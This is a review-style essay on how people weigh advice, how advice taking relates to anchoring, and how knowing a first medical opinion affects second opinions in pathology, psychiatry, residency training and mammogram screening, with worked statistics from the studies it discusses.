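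A more basic objection is that caution about advice may be a good habit that looks like a mistake in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that outside the experiment, trusting people too readily can do serious harm. This is a reasonable defence of people who meet an anonymous adviser on a screen, but it applies less well to a doctor who knows the colleague and has no reason to suspect bad faith.

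The diagnostic example shows that a doctor who always gives a colleague's opinion the same weight can give it too little in one case and too much in another. If the colleague's "present" counts as an estimate of 100 per cent, the correct weight is 0.47 when the colleague's errors are unrelated to the doctor's and 0.13 when they overlap. A doctor who always used a weight of 0.3 would answer 51 per cent in both cases, but the correct answer is 63 per cent in the first and 39 per cent in the second.

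### The apparent conflict with anchoring

Research on anchoring seems to show that people rely too much on numbers they are given, and research on advice that they rely on them too little. Part of this conflict comes from the standard of comparison. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the anchor came from a wheel of fortune and deserved no weight, so an anchoring index of 0.36 was too high. An ordinary adviser's estimate deserves more than the 0.37 weight that people give it. The index is roughly comparable to a weight of advice, because it equals the share of the way people move towards the anchor if everyone moves the same share. Someone who moved about a third of the way towards every number would therefore rely too much on the wheel and too little on the adviser. The close match between the two figures is partly luck, since random anchors usually have weaker effects than the wheel did.

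Another possible resolution is that people anchor on whichever estimate came first. In a standard anchoring experiment, they see a number before making an estimate, whereas in an advice experiment they make their own estimate first and then adjust it too little. Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, compares the two designs and reports a result that fits this idea. People estimated the populations of countries, received further figures and estimated again. They were more likely to reject the new figure if they could see their earlier estimate. If this explanation is right, a doctor who reads a colleague's diagnosis before examining the patient will rely on it too much, and one who examines the patient first will rely on it too little.

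However, whether an estimate is a person's own seems to matter more than its place in a list. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 undergraduates to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Half gave their own estimate and then saw five from other people. The other half saw six estimates from other people, but a letter replaced each food's name, so they could not form their own opinion.

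The students who knew what the food was kept their first estimate 52.5 per cent of the time, and their final answers were off by an average of 76 calories. Those who did not know were off by only 66, because they weighted the six estimates more evenly. They were less confident, however, and apparently did not realise that not knowing had helped them. A simple average of the six estimates would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of about 55. Even the average of two randomly chosen estimates was off by 74, slightly less than the error of the students who knew the food and had six estimates to use.

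The group that did not know the food adopted the first number on the list only 12.3 per cent of the time. Their final answers were no closer to it than to the other five, so being listed first was not enough to make a number an anchor.

In a second experiment, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel named the food but did not ask for an estimate before showing the advice. The students did as badly as before, with an average error of 76. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel regard this as evidence against anchoring, because the students had not given a first estimate. They think people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. Their argument is not conclusive, since someone who reads "a bowl of cooked rice" may silently think of a number and then anchor on it.

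Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, notes that studies comparing explanations for why people discount advice have found less support for anchoring than for two others, that people know their own reasons better than an adviser's and that they believe their own judgement is better. If access to reasons is what matters, a colleague who explains a diagnosis should carry more weight than one who only states it.

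### Advice that people know to be useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. This would not be expected if people anchored only on their own first estimate. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, and the part they attribute to anchoring did not depend on the advice's quality.

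In an earlier work, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) described some advice to participants as random computer-generated numbers with no validity. People could not fully ignore these either. Schultze combines two accounts of anchoring to explain this. People partly misjudged how valid the numbers were, which resembles taking an anchor as a hint. They also tested whether the number might be right, which brought matching facts to mind, as selective accessibility predicts.

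Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, compared advice taking with anchoring by presenting the same number as either advice or an arbitrary anchor. The number influenced participants in both cases, but less when it was arbitrary. The more they used the advice, the more their confidence was affected, whereas their use of the arbitrary anchor was unrelated to their confidence. They apparently did not regard the anchor as information, even though it changed their answers.

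Knowing why advice is wrong may not do much to reduce its influence. In the experiments reported in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019), people estimated health risks after reading how experts had gathered their data. Some experts had used seriously biased samples, but their advice still strongly affected people's estimates, even when people believed it was invalid and even after the researchers had fully explained the problem.

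These results are compatible with the finding that people underuse good advice. Together, the two lines of research suggest that people give better advisers more weight but vary the weight too little, so they rely too much on the worst advice and too little on the best. A doctor giving a second opinion would therefore put too much weight on a poor first opinion and too little on an excellent one.

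### Advice before or after one's own estimate

The best test of whether people anchor on the earlier estimate is to change the order of the estimates. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies that did this. *Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one in which 605 people guessed the age of someone in a photograph and could win a small bonus for accuracy. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, while the others guessed first and could revise their answer after receiving it. The advice was sensible, because it was the median guess from an earlier group.

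People who received this advice before guessing gave fewer answers close to it than people who guessed first. Rader and colleagues call this a push-away effect. Someone who guesses that a person is 41 and then hears 40 may take the advice as confirmation, while someone who hears 40 first may look for reasons why the person is older or younger and move away from a good estimate. People who heard the advice first were indeed less confident in it and more likely to look for further clues.

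Bad advice had the opposite effect in another study, with 1,232 people, in which some participants received extreme guesses, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw such advice before guessing stayed too close to it and were less accurate than those who guessed first. According to the Association for Psychological Science, guessing first was more accurate overall, though both orders were better than having no advice.

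The effect of receiving advice early therefore depends on how sensible the advice is. Extreme advice pulls people towards it, while sensible advice can drive them away. Insufficient adjustment could produce both results if people always start from the advice and feel obliged to move away from it. They would move too little from an absurd number, and any movement from a nearly correct one would tend to make their answer worse.

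Another reason to doubt that advice-taking and anchoring are the same process is that people are consistent in how they take advice, while their anchoring scores are erratic. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß found that differences between the experiments could not fully explain this contrast. A fair comparison, however, would give the same people both tasks in the same setting.

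### Who took part

Hardly any of this evidence comes from professionals working in their own field. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They describe the typical participant as a student or lay person who gets an opinion from an anonymous peer, and give Hütter and Fiedler's experiments as an example. The "experienced" people in Harvey and Fischer's study had received more training in the laboratory, and Rader and colleagues recruited people online.

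One study in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis used 199 professionals from Chile and the Netherlands. Their average weight of advice was 0.40, almost the same as everyone else's. But they were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture, so the result shows only that having a profession does not make people better or worse at taking advice in general.

Doctors might behave differently because they can ask a colleague to explain, they may have to work with that colleague for years, and their mistakes can kill patients. Kämmer and colleagues deliberately left out applied research on medical advice, including trials where doctors see a colleague's diagnosis.

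### Why independence matters

Even a doctor who gives a second opinion exactly the right weight will gain little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose two readers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The error variance of their average is

single reader's error variance × (1 + *r*) / 2

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and averaging halves the variance. If *r* is 0.5, the variance falls by only a quarter. If both readers always make the same mistake, *r* is 1 and the second reading adds nothing. This is why a less accurate colleague who thinks differently can be more useful than a very accurate one who thinks the same way.

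A single calorie estimate was off by an average of 91 calories, and the average of two people's estimates was off by 74. If their errors had been unrelated, averaging would have reduced the error to about 64. The 74-calorie error corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the two people's errors, perhaps because most people have similar mistaken ideas about which foods are fattening.

Advisers who agree because they share errors can look more reliable than advisers who disagree. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, point out that advisers with dependent errors usually agree more but are less accurate than advisers with independent errors. For example, two doctors who trained under the same teacher may agree on nearly every patient because they make the same mistakes.

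People who ask for advice can also make it less independent by mentioning their own estimate. OBHDP (2024), a journal's newsletter, gives the example of someone who asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" It describes five studies of such questions with 6,981 participants. In those studies, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who included their own figure benefited less from averaging it with the adviser's answer, because that answer then shared some of their errors. This supports the suggestion in the Catalogue of Bias that a doctor should ask a colleague an open question, at least when the colleague doesn't need to be told where to look.

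Rader's results support forming an opinion before asking for advice, but doing so can make it harder to keep that opinion from the adviser. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought hard about a decision have their own view more in mind and so are more likely to reveal it. A doctor seeking a second opinion would need to reach a conclusion first and then leave it out of the referral.

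### Pooling independent diagnoses

With diagnoses, a majority vote can take the place of an average. If three doctors are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, at least two of them will be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

or 90 per cent of cases. But if one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two only 60 per cent, the majority will be right in about 79 per cent, and the patient would do better to trust the best doctor alone. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues found this pattern in real diagnoses of breast and skin cancer in 2016. Pooling independent diagnoses beat the best doctor in a group when the doctors were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

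Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, used independent readings by 187 pathologists to estimate how second opinions would affect the diagnosis of skin biopsies. The 240 biopsies ranged from harmless moles to invasive melanoma, and many were difficult cases. Each pathologist read 48 biopsies and assigned each one to one of five categories of severity. A reading counted as a misclassification if its category differed from that of the reference diagnosis, which three experienced pathologists had agreed on.

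The researchers then combined the readings in every possible way. If two pathologists agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, a third reading decided, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle category. Some of the pathologists specialized in skin pathology and others were general pathologists.

| First reader | Second and, if needed, third reader | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
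| Any pathologist | None | 47.9% |
| Any pathologist | Any, for every biopsy | 44.8% |
| Any pathologist | Any, if the first reader wanted one | 45.5% |
| Any pathologist | Any, only after a diagnosis of melanoma | 48.5% |
| General pathologist | None | 52.8% |
| General pathologist | General pathologists | 50.1% |
| General pathologist | Specialists | 40.7% |
| Specialist | None | 40.5% |
| Specialist | Specialists | 36.7% |

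Second opinions for every biopsy reduced misclassification by only about 3 percentage points. They cut the share of biopsies rated too severe from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent, but the share rated too mild stayed at about 42 per cent. Shared mistakes would produce this result, because if most pathologists underrate a biopsy, the second and third readers will probably underrate it too. Some of the low ratings may not be mistakes, since the reference panel may have had a lower threshold for a severe diagnosis than most pathologists do.

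Second opinions improved agreement more than accuracy. Two single readings of the same biopsy agreed 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for two results that included second opinions. A hospital that judged its second-opinion policy by agreement would overestimate how much the policy had helped.

The choice of reader mattered more than adding a second reader. Second opinions from specialists greatly improved general pathologists' diagnoses, but the result was no better than sending the biopsy to one specialist from the start. The rule for choosing which cases got a second opinion also mattered, as it did in the New York tonsillectomy survey. Seeking second opinions only after a diagnosis of melanoma did not reduce misclassification, because later readers mostly moved these diagnoses to milder categories. This corrected some that were too severe but made others too mild.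 Getting second opinions only when pathologists wanted them achieved most of the benefit of getting one for every reading, although they wanted one for only 43 per cent of readings.

None of the pathologists knew what the others had concluded. Piepkorn and colleagues point out that a consultant in ordinary practice usually knows the first diagnosis. If that knowledge makes the consultant repeat the first reader's mistakes, their errors become more closely correlated, and the real gains may be smaller than the modest ones in these simulations.

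## What happens when a professional sees the first opinion

Several teams have studied what happens when professionals see a colleague's opinion before deciding, and most found that it had some influence. It is harder to establish whether the influence made decisions worse, because that depends on how often the colleague is right. In most of the experiments, the researchers set how often the colleague was right.

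### A healthy man described as psychotic

In Maurice Temerlin's 1968 experiment, 15 of 25 psychiatrists (60 per cent) diagnosed a psychosis in a healthy man after hearing a prestigious colleague call him psychotic. The man was an actor playing a scientist and mathematician who had read a book on psychology and wanted to discuss it. Participants chose from 30 descriptions, one of which was a healthy personality. Themantic Education (2019), a psychology teaching site, reports that 28 per cent of the clinical psychologists and 11 per cent of the graduate students who heard the same remark also chose a psychotic disorder. Nobody did so in the two comparison groups, which had heard either nothing about the man or that he was healthy.

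Professional training did not protect against the remark's influence, since the students followed it least often. Perhaps the psychiatrists trusted the colleague more because he belonged to their own profession. There were only 25 psychiatrists, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around their 60 per cent runs from about 41 to 77 per cent, but even 41 per cent would be a large effect.

The remark was also unusually hard to disprove. The colleague had said that the man looked neurotic but was really psychotic, so a psychiatrist who trusted the colleague had little reason to doubt the diagnosis because of the man's ordinary behaviour. Most first opinions do not come with a reason to discount contrary evidence. The psychiatrists also could not question the man or order tests, as they could have with a patient.

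### Pathologists who read the same biopsies twice

Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, used colleagues' actual diagnoses of real patients. They recruited 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease by examining tissue under a microscope. Each read 18 biopsies and sorted them into five classes of severity. At least a year later, they read the same biopsies again without knowing that they had seen them before. This time, a random selection came with another dermatopathologist's diagnosis. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

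Readers often change their minds about a difficult biopsy without prompting, so slides shown without an earlier diagnosis served as the comparison. When readers saw a diagnosis more severe than their own original diagnosis, they moved to a more severe class 1.52 times as often as when they saw none (95 per cent interval 1.34 to 1.73). When they saw a less severe one, they moved to a milder class 1.38 times as often (1.19 to 1.59).

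MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that 31 per cent of the readers had said before the trial that first opinions did not influence them at all. The relative risk of moving upwards was 1.29 for these readers and 1.64 for those who admitted to some influence. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups were almost identical for downward moves. Like the estate agents who denied relying on the listing price, these doctors were poor judges of what had affected them.

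The finding that received most attention is that earlier diagnoses drew readers away from correct ones. MDedge reports separate figures for readers whose own first diagnosis had matched an expert panel's and for those whose had not. After seeing a more severe diagnosis, readers who had been correct raised their own 1.96 times as often as without it (1.31 to 2.93), while readers who had been wrong did so 1.46 times as often (1.27 to 1.68). These figures do not establish that correct readers were easier to sway, because the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance (p is about 0.18) and a ratio does not show how many readers changed their diagnosis. If, for example, 10 per cent of the correct readers and 25 per cent of the others would have raised their diagnosis anyway, seeing the more severe one would add about 10 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second.

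A more serious limit is that the researchers always chose earlier diagnoses that differed from the reader's own initial diagnosis. A reader who had been right the first time therefore saw a wrong diagnosis, and following it could only do harm. In practice, the first opinion would often have been right as well. Two single readings of the same biopsy agreed more than half the time in Piepkorn and colleagues' data, and a first opinion that agrees with a correct reader may stop that reader from wavering. The trial is strong evidence that dermatopathologists respond to a colleague's diagnosis, but it does not measure the net effect on accuracy in ordinary practice.

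The influence might be larger or smaller outside the trial. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers think they may have underestimated it, because some pathologists could have kept notes from the first round and people may be more careful in a test. But Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the influence was large because the biopsies were so hard to diagnose. She adds that second opinions matter most in such cases.

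### The effect on accuracy

Much of the same team also studied what happens when the first opinions are ordinary ones, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) took 100 biopsies, 20 from each class of severity, that 74 dermatopathologists had already read independently. They had 151 others give second and third opinions. The second reader saw the first diagnosis, and the third reader saw both. The researchers combined the three diagnoses by the same majority rule as Piepkorn and colleagues, and compared the results with combinations of three independent readings.

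| | One reader | Three blinded readers | Three readers, the later ones seeing earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis accurate | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agree | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agree, when the final diagnosis is wrong | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three differ | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Seeing the earlier diagnoses made the readers agree more, including on wrong answers, but it did not make the final diagnosis less accurate. A second reading is worth less if it repeats the mistakes of the first, but a colleague's diagnosis probably also helped the later readers avoid some mistakes of their own. These two effects probably came close to cancelling out. Under the definition of bias that Sackett adopted, an influence that leaves the average error unchanged would not count as a bias.

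The comparison cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference of 0.7 percentage points has an interval from roughly −2.7 to 4.1. Kerr and colleagues also did not randomise readers to see or not see the earlier diagnoses. The blinded readings came from an earlier study, whose participants had slightly less experience, which might have hidden a small harm from seeing the first opinion.

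Agreement also becomes a less reliable sign of accuracy when readers can see earlier readers' answers. The figures in the table imply that a unanimous diagnosis was wrong about 12 per cent of the time when the readers were blinded and 15 per cent when they were not. Yet third readers felt more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, by an average of 0.56 points on a six-point scale of which they mostly used only the top three. For one biopsy, a melanoma of the most serious class, seven of the 16 sets of unblinded readings gave a final diagnosis at least two classes too mild. In two of those seven, all three readers chose the same wrong class.

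### Suggestions that are wrong half the time

Experiments on doctors in training have mostly used written cases with a suggested diagnosis at the top. In *Accepting Diagnostic Suggestions by Residents* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 24 residents judged six suggestions, three of which were right. They accepted 74 per cent of the right suggestions and 53 per cent of the wrong ones.

The same researchers then gave 38 internal medicine residents eight cases, with 75 seconds per case. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) states in its text that residents accepted 52 per cent of the wrong suggestions, but the mean scores imply a lower figure. Residents earned a point for each of the four wrong suggestions they rejected, and the two halves of the group averaged 2.53 and 2.16 points, so they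 rejected about 59 per cent and accepted about 41 per cent. The text's figure of 80 per cent for right suggestions does match the scores.

Neither experiment had a group that worked without suggestions, but before the second one, 15 similar residents had diagnosed its cases unaided. They solved 82 per cent of the cases that later came with a wrong suggestion, and 70 per cent of those that came with a right one. Comparing the two groups, a wrong suggestion cost about 23 percentage points and a right one gained about 10. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the gains and losses balance when

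10*p* = 23(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 0.70. So if colleagues were right more than 70 per cent of the time on cases like these, the residents would do better with suggestions than without. This is only a rough estimate, because judging a suggestion is easier than producing a diagnosis, and few people did the unaided version. It is still much lower than the 34 times in 35 that a family physician would have to be right to help students in the simulated heart attack. The residents' cases were harder, so they had more to gain from help.

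Van den Berge and colleagues also tested whether residents learn to trust a good source. Half of them saw the four right suggestions first, but this did not make them more willing to accept the wrong ones that followed, and their score on the wrong suggestions was slightly higher. However, the residents apparently received no feedback, so they could not be sure that the first four suggestions had been right.

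Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) preregistered their study, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. They wrote six referral letters to an emergency department and gave them to interns (medical students in their clinical years). For each intern, two letters gave only the main complaint, two also suggested the right diagnosis, and two also suggested a plausible wrong one, such as appendicitis for a woman with a twisted ovary. The analysis included 39 interns.

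| | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and interns who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly better than those who saw none. Treating the two averages as independent gives an interval for the effect of a wrong suggestion from about 0.10 worse to 0.20 better. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate harm, but not one as large as Meyer and colleagues found. In their study, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 30 percentage points among doctors and 65 among students.

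The scoring may explain part of the contrast. Staal and colleagues counted whether each diagnosis was right, not whether it matched the letter. About half the diagnoses were wrong even without a suggestion, and an intern who would have been wrong anyway could adopt the suggested wrong diagnosis without lowering the accuracy score. Nearly all of Meyer and colleagues' participants could solve their case unaided, so almost any influence from a wrong diagnosis would have lowered their accuracy.

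The interns' results also varied from case to case. All 12 who saw no suggestion recognised heart failure, but only 11 of the 16 who saw the right suggestion did. The right suggestion can hardly have caused the gap, so it shows how much chance affects groups this small. Only 44 of the 97 people who started the survey finished it, and those 44 may have been unusually conscientious.

Interns reported considering fewer diagnoses when they saw a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. This resembles premature closure, although a shorter list is no worse if it omits only unlikely diagnoses. The interns also wrote their lists after diagnosing all six cases, so the lists may not reflect what they considered while diagnosing each case.

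### Questions at the bedside

A written case already contains the findings, but Meyer and colleagues' participants had to collect them from the simulated patient, which gave a wrong diagnosis more opportunities to do harm. Among the students who heard "pulmonary embolism", those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to recognise the heart attack. Students who had listed these two features among the typical symptoms of a heart attack before the exercise were no more likely to ask about them than those who had not. Not knowing what to ask therefore does not fully explain the students' difficulty.

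These students typically asked only one question about the symptoms or risk factors of an embolism, although selective accessibility predicts that they would look mainly for signs of one. Many therefore seem to have accepted the diagnosis without testing it or looking for support. Students who heard the correct diagnosis also asked fewer questions than those who heard none, with a median of five instead of seven. This did no harm here, but it would have made them less likely to notice a mistake.

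The doctors asked about as many questions whether or not they had heard a diagnosis, but they treated the patient differently. Sixteen of the 21 who had heard no diagnosis gave nitroglycerine, a drug that relieves pain from the heart, compared with 4 of the 19 who had heard "pulmonary embolism". The irrelevant percentages in Brewer and colleagues' experiment had no such effect on treatment, perhaps because a named disease, unlike a percentage, has its own treatment.

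### Choosing a treatment

Second opinions are often about what to do, and reasonable doctors may disagree. For *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?* (2012), Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues gave Israeli specialists eight invented cases with a choice of treatments. One group also read what another physician had recommended. The participants were 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists, respectively 46 and 64 per cent of those in the country.

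Surgeons who read that a colleague had suggested an intervention tended to choose more interventionist treatment than those who did not (odds ratio 1.44, interval 1.12 to 1.85). Among neurologists, the odds ratio was 1.09 (interval 0.81 to 1.46). Experience made no detectable difference in either specialty.

It would be a mistake to conclude that first opinions influence surgeons but not neurologists. One result is statistically significant and the other is not, but that does not mean that they differ significantly from each other. Testing this requires the standard error of each odds ratio's logarithm, which can be worked out from the intervals as 0.129 and 0.150:

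z = (ln 1.437 − ln 1.087) / √(0.129² + 0.150²) ≈ 1.4

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap this large would arise fairly often by chance if the two specialties were equally open to influence.

The effect on surgeons also varied from case to case. It was statistically significant in four of the eight cases, but would remain significant in only two after correcting for running eight tests. Surgeons may follow a colleague's opinion when the choice is close and ignore it when they have a firm view.

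None of these shifts was clearly an error, because the researchers had deliberately written cases with no plainly best treatment. *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* (Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues, 2010), an earlier summary of the survey, suggests that more than anchoring was involved. Surgeons chose more conservative treatment when they knew the patient planned to consult someone else afterwards. They had no other opinion to anchor on, so they may have been thinking of how their advice would look to a colleague.

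### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence from routine work on a far larger scale. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Some centres set the computer system to hide the first reader's decision from the second, while others leave it visible. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women from 43 centres.

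When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8 per cent if it was hidden. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of women either way.

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if second readers treated the first decision as evidence. Screening found cancer in fewer than 1 per cent of the women, but in 14.5 per cent of those whom the first reader in an unblinded pair wanted to recall. A decision to recall is therefore strong evidence, while a decision not to recall only confirms what the second reader already expects. Some increase in agreement after a decision to recall is justified, though nobody knows whether 5 percentage points is the right amount. Cooper and colleagues object that when the first two readers agree, no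 third reader reviews the case, so some of the benefit of double reading is lost.

The effect on patients is less clear. After disagreements were settled, centres recalled 3.96 per cent of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16 per cent otherwise. They found cancer in 0.88 per cent of women with blinding and 0.86 per cent without. Blinding was associated with two fewer recalls per thousand women and no fewer cancers detected. But first readers also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, 5.09 against 5.35 per cent, and blinding the second reader cannot have caused that. At least part of the difference must come from the centres themselves. Six centres that used both arrangements had a similar drop in recalls, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but readers there could choose when to switch the blinding on or off.

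Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch comparison with a different result. Blinded pairs found 83 per cent of cancers and unblinded pairs 76 per cent, but blinding also led to about 2.4 more biopsies of harmless tissue per thousand women. The Dutch programme had no third reader. If one reader's concern is enough for a recall, extra disagreement produces more recalls, both necessary and unnecessary. Having someone else settle disagreements prevents many of the unnecessary ones. Whether blinding is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how a programme handles disagreements.

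Second readers also seem to consider whose opinion they are seeing. In Scotland, the screening system at first hides the earlier decision, but the second reader can choose to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. This is sensible if experienced readers are better. The researchers found no link between how often a pair agreed and how many cancers it found, but with so few readers they could easily have missed a link. They also could not tell when a second reader had looked at the first reader's decision.

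A radiologist may also see a colleague's report on an earlier scan of the same patient. There is little experimental evidence on this. *Why we still miss breast cancers* illustrates the danger with the case of a 43-year-old woman whose radiologist judged calcium deposits in her breast benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased and looked suspicious, and surgery revealed a 4.5-centimetre area of early cancer. In interviews for *Role of Augmented Reality in Tertiary Care*, one specialist said they usually just look at what a colleague has reported, "because I'm always going to agree". These two examples don't show how common the problem is.

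### The experiments and screening studies compared

| Study | Who gave the later opinion | How accurate was the earlier opinion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temerlin | 25 psychiatrists | Always wrong | 60% diagnosed psychosis, against none without the remark |
| Vashitz and colleagues | 172 orthopaedic surgeons | No clear right answer | Odds ratio 1.44 for more interventionist treatment |
| Vashitz and colleagues | 160 neurologists | No clear right answer | Odds ratio 1.09, not significant |
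| Elmore and colleagues | 149 dermatopathologists | Always different from the reader's own | Relative risk 1.52 upwards and 1.38 downwards |
| Kerr and colleagues | 151 dermatopathologists | As in ordinary reading | 69.9% accurate, against 69.2% when blinded |
| van den Berge and colleagues, first study | 24 residents | Half wrong | Accepted 53% of wrong suggestions |
| van den Berge and colleagues, second study | 38 residents | Half wrong | Accepted about 41% of wrong suggestions |
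| Meyer and colleagues | 44 hospital doctors | Always wrong | 65% correct, against 95% without it |
| Staal and colleagues | 39 interns | Half wrong | Accuracy 0.51 after a wrong suggestion, 0.46 after none |
| Cooper and colleagues | 420 mammogram readers | As in routine screening | Agreed with 74.7% of recalls, against 69.8% when blinded |

The largest harms occurred when the earlier opinion was always wrong. Studies by Kerr et al. and Cooper et al. used first opinions of ordinary accuracy and found no clear harm, but they did not randomise readers. The missing experiment would randomise readers and use first opinions that are right as often as they are in practice.

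None of the experiments seems to have a published direct replication, although van den Berge and colleagues' two studies come close to repeating each other. Work from 2025 and 2026 consists mainly of interviews, advice and criticism of methods. Martínez and Martínez object that such designs cannot separate anchoring from confirmation bias, and this objection applies to every row of the table.

### Why second opinions often disagree with the first

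Second opinions often contradict first opinions, which may seem odd if first opinions have so much influence. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites a review in which second opinions sought by patients with various conditions changed the diagnosis, treatment or expected outcome in 10 to 62 per cent of cases. In a German programme described in *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany*, independent specialists confirmed only a third of the original treatment recommendations. For knees, they confirmed 26.2 per cent, although earlier studies had found agreement of 58.6 to 85.6 per cent.

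In *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions*, Lenza, Buchbinder and colleagues (2017) followed 485 Brazilian patients whose surgeons had recommended spinal surgery. Two other doctors examined each patient separately, without knowing the first diagnosis or the proposed operation. If they both favoured surgery or could not agree, a panel of spine surgeons decided. Of the 425 patients who completed the process, only 143 (33.6 per cent) were again advised to have surgery, and 66 to have the same operation.

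The paper's abstract gives the number of patients whose diagnoses differed as 290, or 59.8 per cent, but the results describe 257 matching diagnoses, which would leave 228 that differed, or 47 per cent. The abstract probably repeats the 290 by mistake, since that is also the number of patients the two doctors referred to the panel.

Patients who get second opinions are not typical. *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* (Greenfield, Pliskin and colleagues, 2012) cites surveys in which 16 to 42 per cent of patients sought one. In an Israeli survey, *Seeking a second medical opinion*, 38 per cent of those who had sought one wanted to check a diagnosis or doubted the recommended treatment. If patients' doubts are even slightly well founded, first and second opinions will disagree more often for these patients than they would for patients in general. Suppose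 that doctors are wrong about 100 patients in every 1,000, and that 40 per cent of those 100 seek a second opinion, compared with 10 per cent of the other 900. Then 130 patients seek one, and 40 of them, or 31 per cent, had a wrong first opinion, compared with 10 per cent of all patients.

The Brazilian study included only patients who already had a recommendation for surgery, so the second assessment could only confirm or reject it. Some disagreement was likely even if both sets of doctors were equally good, because the study left out patients whose first surgeon had wrongly decided against operating. The second doctors also followed a different procedure, in which a panel had to approve surgery. Their advice may have been better, but the disagreement alone does not show this.

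A first opinion can influence later ones even when disagreement is common. The Brazilian assessors had not seen the first diagnosis, so they could not have anchored on it. In Kerr and colleagues' study, later readers saw the earlier diagnoses and agreed more as a result, but about 40 per cent of the sets of three readings still contained a disagreement. To measure the influence, researchers need to compare blinded and unblinded opinions on similar patients, which field studies of second opinions rarely do.

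### Hiding the first opinion

Elmore argues in UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* that doctors should not see the first opinion if the purpose is to get an independent one. The evidence supports her on independence, since blinded dermatopathologists agreed less with one another's mistakes and blinded mammogram readers disagreed more with decisions to recall. But it does not show that blinding makes the final diagnosis more accurate, except perhaps in the Dutch screening programme, where blinding came with more unnecessary biopsies.

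More than 60 per cent of the dermatopathologists in Elmore's trial said they preferred to have the first report. They had some reason to, because it may contain facts as well as a conclusion. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that it can include critical information that a second reader needs. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, pathologists examining 99 skin lesions all agreed on 36 when they saw only the tissue and on 51 when they also had clinical information. Such information could plausibly help, although greater agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

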